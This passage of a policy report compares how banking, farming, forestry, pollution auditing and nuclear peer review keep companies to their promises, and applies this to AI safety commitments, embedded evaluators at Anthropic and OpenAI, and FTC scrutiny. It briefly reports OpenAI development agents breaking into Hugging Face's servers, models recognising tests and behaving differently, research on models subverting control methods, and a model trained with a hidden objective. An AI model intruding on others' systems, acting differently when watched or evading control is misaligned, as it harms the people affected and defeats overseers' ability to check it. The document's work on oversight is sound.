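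The rules themselves got stricter. According to the history on the Equator Principles website, a 2006 revision lowered the minimum size of a covered project from $50 million to $10 million. In 2013 the signatories extended the rules to some corporate loans, which narrowed the loophole that bankers had described. In 2020 they added assessments of climate and human rights risks.

Haack and colleagues conclude that easy entry can be good because it exposes many companies to later pressure. Fair trade coffee suggests the opposite, since its American certifier, Fair Trade USA, made joining easier and the standard then weakened. One likely reason for the difference is that Fair Trade USA earned fees from the companies it certified, while the banks' main watchdog, BankTrack, is a network of campaign groups that gains nothing when another bank signs up.

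Even so, BankTrack's victories have been limited. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes the group's 2020 review of 37 high-risk projects that banks had financed under the rules. For 24 of them, BankTrack could not find evidence of a process for consulting local people, evidence of a way for them to complain, or both. Its campaign after banks financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline helped bring about the latest revision of the rules, but didn't end lending to new fossil fuel projects.

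The commitment also proved reversible. In March 2024, Reuters reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citi, one of the founders, had left the group, although all four said the principles would still inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024). Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* noted that the departures followed changes to the group's governance and came while Republicans were attacking banks for their environmental policies. Membership had fallen from 138 to 126 by June 2026. Embarrassment seems to hold a company to its commitments only while it cares more about the people a retreat would anger than about those who want one.

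### Does one AI company's caution push its rivals?

Anthropic hopes for a similar process among competitors and calls it a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a safety practice and does well, customers, recruits and officials may begin to ask other developers for it. Those developers then have to adopt it too or explain why they won't. The order in which companies adopted three common practices is a rough test of this idea.

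| Practice | Who went first | Who followed | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier safety framework** | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025; xAI, August 2025, after a February draft | Government requests and deadlines tied to summits in Britain, Seoul and Paris |
| **System card (a safety report on a particular model)** | OpenAI, with GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google, December 2023; xAI, with Grok 4, August 2025 | Google researchers had proposed shorter "model cards" in 2018 |
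| **Outside testing for dangerous abilities before release** | OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 | Google, by early 2024 | The White House commitments of July 2023 |

Anthropic led clearly on only one of the three, so it doesn't simply set the pace for others to follow. The dates suggest that governments also influenced companies. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the week or so before it. All 12 companies that METR counted as having published policies in 2025 were among the 20 that had signed.

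Legal requirements can't explain the early adoptions, because European rules for the most capable models only began to apply in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026. Fear of future laws may have contributed. Companies covered by these laws now have a legal reason to keep publishing, whatever their rivals do.

Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks contained more than when they appeared. Most follow the structure of its 2023 policy, which METR, then part of another organization, had helped develop. An outside group worked out a method, one company showed it was practical, and governments then asked other companies for something similar. This is an achievement for Anthropic's strategy, but it needed governments to set a deadline.

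Public pressure is easiest to see when a company is late to publish safety information. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission, and xAI published a card the following month. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short safety report. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices that summer and organized a letter of complaint from 60 British politicians. The protest and letter came after the report, so they can't have caused it, but they gave Google more reason to publish on time in future.

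Similar behavior can also have a common cause. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same in July. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, but both companies' models were also becoming more capable at about the same time.

Anthropic was the first of the three leading developers to reserve the right to do less if a competitor did less, and the other two had followed by April 2025. Anyone who credits Anthropic with a race to the top because other developers adopted frameworks after it did should, by the same reasoning, blame it for a race to the bottom on these exceptions.

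Banking provides better evidence that companies influence one another. Contreras and colleagues studied 18,729 collaborations among institutions that financed projects together between 2003 and 2014. Institutions under the most pressure from partners that had adopted the Equator Principles were 33% more likely to adopt them than institutions under the least. Banks share large loans, so a bank that follows the Principles has a direct interest in its partners' conduct. Leading AI developers seldom build anything together, so the nearest equivalents may be cloud providers and large business customers, which could refuse to deal with a developer without an adequate safety policy.

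Contreras and colleagues also found that public campaigns increased adoption, but the very largest institutions were relatively unresponsive to them. This is discouraging for AI campaigners, whose targets include some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Independent money and the freedom to break with allies

In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement*, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Resources are a particular problem in AI safety because some of its largest donors have had stakes in AI companies. A group that wants to criticize those companies freely needs other sources of funding, or enough money of its own to keep going if a donor withdraws.

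The Future of Life Institute has that kind of security. In 2021, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, is an Anthropic investor, but the institute still attacked the company in November 2026, when two of its other founders signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) compares Anthropic's statements with one another. It sets Amodei's warning that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" beside the company's stock market filing, which discloses that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code and warns that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed these facts because it takes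 the danger seriously. But critics could make this comparison without leaked documents, because a company that talks a lot about safety publishes much of the evidence that can be used against it.

Smaller watchdogs are more vulnerable. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the subpoena had made it almost impossible for his group to buy insurance. The group still accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking its own framework, but a less determined group might have stopped its work.

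Organic farming shows what people can do when they no longer trust a standard they helped create. In 2018, farmers who objected to soilless crops and crowded livestock operations founded the Real Organic Project. Members must already hold the government's organic certificate, and they must also grow crops in soil and give animals real access to pasture. The project doesn't charge farmers for certification, so it doesn't lose income when it turns one away.

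It has certified more than 1,000 farms, compared with about 17,000 certified organic farms in the United States. Regenerative Organic Certified, which the Rodale Institute, Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's started around the same time, adds rules on soil health, animal welfare and workers' pay and conditions. More than 100 brands use it. Like the stricter labels that followed the split in fair trade, these labels give committed shoppers a choice, but they haven't changed the national standard. The Center for Food Safety and several organic farms sued the government to keep hydroponic crops out of organic certification, and lost in 2021.

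### Whether radicals help moderates

Moderate groups often worry that protesters will discredit them. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested whether this happens in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had radical demands and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

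Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. This suggests that PauseAI, which makes a sweeping demand but obeys the law, may do little to make moderate groups look reasonable.

The radicals themselves tend to lose support. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with protesters who blocked highways or vandalized property, and supported their cause less as a result. In a 2018 experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, violence by anti-racist protesters increased support for the white nationalists they opposed.

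Experiments like these measure people's opinions shortly after they read a description, and those opinions may not predict how they will vote or what a company will do. Evidence from real protests is mixed. Surveys before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major British motorway in November 2022 found that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, but they had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that peaceful American protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans.

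Attention can also help a cause even if people dislike the protesters. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer about Insulate Britain, which blocked roads to demand better home insulation. The group said its direct action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a far more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes.

### Protesters, watchdogs and insiders in 2026

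The protest wing of AI safety is still small. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's offices, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The November protest outside the same offices was about as large. One of the march's demands was that chief executives commit to pause if everyone else does, which is close to what Anthropic now says about slowing down.

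Violence has already put the movement's reputation at risk. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

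Watchdogs such as the Midas Project need expertise more than large numbers of people. They read policies closely and can embarrass a company within days of a release. OpenAI and Google have answered their complaints with explanations, but neither company withdrew a model in response. A watchdog can show that a company broke its word, but the company can wait for the news to pass unless customers, officials or employees act on the finding.

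Employees have more direct power because companies need them. In 2018 thousands of Google workers objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when its staff had less bargaining power and military work had become more acceptable in the industry. Safety researchers at AI companies have similar influence today, but they can lose their jobs and their access if they use it.

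These approaches can support one another. A researcher inside a company can explain why a safeguard is weak, a watchdog can check it against the published policy, and protesters can draw reporters' attention to it. The approaches can also interfere with one another. An employee may find it harder to win an argument about testing if her managers associate safety advocates with protesters shouting outside.

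### The case against a mass movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that trying to recruit the public would do more harm than good. Popular movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a limit on the computing power used to train a model, for instance, could end up defending a limit that no longer matters. Supporters would also have no visible measure of success, comparable to a fall in road deaths, to tell them when to change course.

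Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward whatever angers people most, such as job losses or data centers. It could also make real public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so partly because the opposition seemed genuine. If safety donors had paid to organize that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, which he thinks unlikely when both depend on the same donors. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues didn't test groups that shared donors, so they don't settle this. Leicht prefers narrow organizations that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young.

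One of his opponents, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and that those who take part will shape the rules. People who already worry about their jobs or children could become allies, which would bring in far more supporters. But a poll that Transformer cites found that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. A coalition might therefore win laws on chatbots and employment that don't reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

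Leicht's point about changing demands is persuasive for technical rules, but it applies much less to the demand that companies keep their published promises. That demand is easy to explain and doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and outsiders can tell whether it has been met. But a company can satisfy it by promising less, so campaigners have to treat the withdrawal of a promise as seriously as a breach.

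## Independent checking and who pays for it

Campaigners can hold a company to a promise only if someone finds out whether the company kept it. Companies often hire outside auditors for this, but an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how auditors of polluting factories were chosen and paid.

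### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the safeguards were strong. The regulator could bar a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

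Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, showed how badly audits worked when the polluting plants paid for them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but when independent engineers took measurements, 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, which let those plants pass without looking suspiciously clean.

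The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

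Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system, and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported less pollution at the plants that paid them. The new system therefore didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average). The improvement was clear only for water pollution and came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. Still, this is one of very few auditing studies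 to measure whether a reform reduced the harm it targeted.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The effect of accuracy pay can be partly separated from the rest, because reported pollution jumped when that pay began in the second year, though something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without repeat checks might just give auditors more money for the same invented numbers, and repeat checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

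Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had lacked such powers.

### Who controls a forest label

Gujarat's auditors checked plants against limits that the government had set. A private certifier also decides what its standard requires, so it matters who controls the certifier as well as who pays the inspector.

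Environmental groups, timber businesses and human rights groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Its members belong to an economic, social or environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer and poorer countries have equal weight. Timber companies therefore can't rewrite the rules on their own, however many of them join. Growers in Fair Trade USA had no seats in its governance, so they lacked this kind of protection.

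The American timber industry's trade association responded with its own program, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in the mid-1990s. At first, companies reported on their own progress. The program later brought in outside auditors, split from the trade association, and adopted a board with equal numbers of economic, social and environmental members. In 2010 the sociologist Christine Overdevest concluded that competition with the FSC had raised the program's standards. The trade association had also expelled members that didn't comply, which the chemical industry's association never did under Responsible Care. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found in 2003 that the forestry program tended to attract cleaner firms, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

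The evidence that FSC certification saves forests is mixed. Allen Blackman and colleagues compared certified and similar uncertified forests in Mexico and found no significant effect on deforestation. Daniela Miteva and colleagues estimated that certification in Indonesia reduced deforestation there by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Forest loss is also an incomplete measure, because a logged forest can lose its animals even if it keeps its trees. In 2024 Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reported that camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo had recorded more mammals in the certified areas, especially the large mammals that hunters prefer.

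The FSC's chambers control its rules, but a forestry company still picks its inspector from an approved list and pays the fee, as plants did in Gujarat. Greenpeace International, an early supporter, left the FSC in 2018 and complained that its standards protected forests much better in some countries than in others. Balanced governance can make a written standard harder to weaken, but inspectors still need a reason to report what they find.

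### How nuclear operators inspect one another

US electric utilities also pay for their own inspectors through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of the people best able to judge it.

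Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't solely responsible, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Peer inspection can also overlook serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the commission had missed for years.

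Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the available insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The commission backs this system with its power to shut a plant.

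AI developers share a reputation to some extent, as the airline comparison suggests, but they don't pay for one another's accidents. They are also direct rivals, whereas most utilities in INPO's early years sold electricity in separate territories and could show one another their plants without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, but letting a competitor's staff examine unreleased models and training methods would hurt a company's competitive position far more, so AI companies have mostly turned to outside organizations.

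### Bringing evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it, and because the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its own use of the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers came from an earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught the problem.

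Models can also recognize a test and behave differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. The Gujarat plants could similarly run their pollution controls on the day of an audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming, but engineers could come back unannounced. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to study records of what models did during ordinary work, which requires access to the company's internal systems.

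An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works within a company and sees some of what its employees see. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, the heads of several leading developers endorsed embedding evaluators. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, control over what they write, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several signers lead evaluation organizations that would get the work, but their conditions would also make it harder for companies to influence the evaluations.

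By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published terms with evaluators. These two arrangements show how much the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Who chooses the evaluator?** | The company and METR agree to work together | The company and Transluce agree, and OpenAI approves each team member |
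| **Who pays?** | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| **What can the evaluator see?** | Internal data on models, computing and staffing; about 15 interviews | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected safety tests |
| **What can the company remove?** | Any information that isn't already public | Non-public information, plus all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
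| **Who sees the full findings?** | Anthropic | OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, states that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute over access or redactions to the board committee.

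Transluce is one of four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind for signs of misalignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked much like contract work.

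Critics compared the program with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could deter employees with something to report, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on METR's investigation.

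Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but gives the company some control over the evidence. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise.

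### Independence without a fee

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funds come from foundations, individual donors and government bodies. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat, where the auditor's pay depended on the plant's goodwill, but not every tie to AI companies. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR has many other donors, so it could probably manage without that money.

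Access is harder to replace than funding. An evaluator can find another donor, but only Anthropic can let it study Anthropic's unreleased models. METR ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies shaped the process, including a "silent exit" option and METR's decisions about which redactions to contest. An option to leave quietly may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it is most useful to a company that doesn't like its results.

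Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it names is Accenture, a consulting firm that agreed in 2025 to build a joint business with Anthropic around selling Claude to companies. Accenture is so large that it may well not depend on Anthropic. But it would have trouble meeting the stricter rule in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

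### When the evaluator disagrees

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested what happens when an evaluator reaches an awkward conclusion. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Doubling the pace of progress would cross a threshold in the company's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

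METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The uncertainty is large. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgment that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration, perhaps 80%.

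In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator thus publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about itself on one of the industry's most sensitive subjects, which an auditor under Gujarat's old system would have had little reason to do.

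Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety advocates should take that reason seriously, since a public guide to speeding up AI research could make the race worse. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information for any reason. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect particular interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.

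An evaluator can sometimes get a company to correct its account. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected the company to revise the public report to resemble the updated review. But revising a report is a much smaller step than delaying a model, and METR can't require either.

### Proposals for a stronger system

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators stay in a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would first examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Continuous work would help with a weakness of the current pilots, since a company that knows an evaluation will last six weeks can postpone a risky project until it ends. Apollo Research's *Principles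 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators focus on trying to disprove specific safety claims. It warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

Others want a market of private certifiers. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to meet them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. This could bring in expertise that governments lack, and regulators would have a reason to find cheaper methods. But they would also compete for customers, like the licensed auditors that Gujarat's plants could choose between. Clark and Hadfield expected governments to keep private regulators honest by threatening to revoke their licenses. Gujarat's auditors formally faced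 the same threat, but it didn't work until someone began repeating their measurements.

The Institute for Security and Technology questioned a proposed framework for governing advanced AI that assumes a private assessment industry will grow from nothing. There are only about five leading developers, so a government could do the assessments itself. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models at taxpayers' expense, although developers give it access voluntarily.

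Insurers are another possible source of discipline because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. This could work for common failures, such as an agent that leaks data. It would help much less with catastrophes. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover them.

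Paying evaluators from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would cost companies of this size little. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that comes to about $265,000. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A levy of 0.01% on that would raise $1.68 million, enough for six evaluations of that size, though trained evaluators are harder to find than the money.

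### Scoring METR's work at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most thorough of the current arrangements that have produced results. The table gives each arrangement one point for each of the four changes in Gujarat that the arrangement reproduces, and a fifth point if a regulator can act on the findings.

| What Gujarat had | What METR's assessment had | Points |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigned the auditor | Anthropic agreed to work with METR and could have chosen someone else | 0 |
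| A central pool paid the auditor | Donors paid, and METR took no fee from Anthropic | 1 |
| Independent engineers repeated some measurements | No second team repeated METR's analysis | 0 |
| Accurate auditors earned more | METR gained nothing for accuracy beyond its reputation | 0 |
| A regulator received the report and could punish the plant | METR could publish its conclusions, but nobody had to act on them | 0 |

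A score of one out of five is a little harsh. METR is a nonprofit whose reputation depends on being right, while Gujarat's audit firms sold a document that plants had to file. METR also had no client to please in the ordinary sense, and it published an unwelcome conclusion. That suggests independent funding alone can help a good deal when the evaluator cares about the result. An evaluator's good motives are a fragile basis for a whole industry, though, because the next evaluator may care less, and a company can choose whichever one it finds easiest to work with.

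Assigning evaluators at random would be the simplest feature to add. Evaluators have different specialties, so developers could agree on a list of qualified organizations for each kind of risk and let an outside body choose from it. A second team could then repeat part of the analysis from the same confidential data, without knowing the first team's findings.

Rewarding accuracy is harder with AI models than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same smoke twice, because nobody knows a model's true danger. One solution is to plant a known problem and see who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did something similar at Anthropic in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its weights or training data.

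## Giving safety claims legal force

METR could publish an awkward conclusion about Anthropic but couldn't fine the company or delay a model, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's water or electricity. Lawmakers and campaigners in other industries have made companies' claims and promises binding in four ways: defining a term in law, applying general rules against misleading customers and investors, requiring companies to publish a policy and follow it, and persuading companies to sign a contract with representatives of the people at risk.

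### A legal definition

Before 1990, the meaning of "organic" in the United States depended on the state and the certifier. The Organic Foods Production Act of that year made it a legal term, and national rules took effect in 2002. Misusing the word can now be a crime. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold well over $100 million of grain as organic, though most of it wasn't, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison for fraud.

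The definition also bound the government. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower, sued over synthetic ingredients, and in *Harvey v. Veneman* (2005) the court agreed with three of his nine complaints that the Department of Agriculture's rules were looser than the act allowed. One concerned dairy cows. The act required them to eat organic feed for a year before a farm could sell their milk as organic, but the department had let farmers converting a whole herd use up to 20% ordinary feed for the first nine months.

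Harvey's victory lasted less than a year. That November, Congress amended the act to permit approved synthetic ingredients and to give converting dairy farms a new exception for feed grown on their own land. Legal standards can therefore be weakened too, but it takes a public act of Congress, and anyone can look up the old and new wording.

A legal definition can also protect sellers. In 2010 another appeals court ruled that shoppers couldn't use state law to challenge the organic label on milk from a certified dairy, but they could still sue over the dairy's other claims about how it treated its cows.

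No US law reserves the word "safe" for AI models that pass a particular test, and it is probably too early for one, since nobody knows which test would justify the word. Legislators could start with a narrower claim that officials can check, such as "independently evaluated". The law could allow developers to use that term only if the evaluator takes no money from them, has access to specified records and is free to publish its conclusions.

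### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a false safety claim without a definition of "safe". Under its general power over deceptive practices, it has to show that the claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Since 1992 the commission's Green Guides have explained how it applies this test to environmental advertising. They warn against broad terms such as "eco-friendly", because customers may read them as claiming many benefits that the company can't prove, and advise naming a specific benefit instead. The guides are only advice, so the commission still has to prove deception in each case. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense unless the company had notice that the practice was illegal. The commission gave Kohl's and Walmart that notice in 2010,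 when it warned them about selling rayon as bamboo. In 2022 Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million for continuing to do it, sometimes with claims that the fabric was good for the environment.

European Union rules that took effect on September 27, 2026 are stricter. They ban generic environmental claims such as "green" unless the company can demonstrate excellent environmental performance by a recognized standard. A company can't use a sustainability label unless a public authority set it up or an independent body monitors compliance. Promises about future environmental performance need a detailed public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an outside expert has to check progress regularly. A separate proposal would have required companies to have environmental claims verified before using them, but it stalled in 2025.

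These rules don't cover AI safety, but a similar law could. An AI company that advertised its plans to make future models safe would then need targets, deadlines and an outside expert's regular reports. Anthropic already publishes a list of safety goals, so it might comply with such a law more easily than competitors that publish less.

The FTC has already challenged a safety claim about an AI product. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's claim was fairly easy to test, because an investigator can carry a knife through a scanner. Proving that a company misled customers about the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder.

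On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. With the marketing and safeguard records, investigators could compare what each company advertised with what it did.

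Twelve days later the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Almazora (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic's prospectus also covers its possible liability for what AI agents do. The commission has not publicly accused either company of deceiving customers.

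The inquiry is also political. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's security designation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has told investors it could face enforcement that similar rivals might not. The subpoena to OpenAI suggests that Anthropic was not the government's only target. But officials who can punish misleading safety claims can also use that power against a company whose opinions they dislike, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two uses apart.

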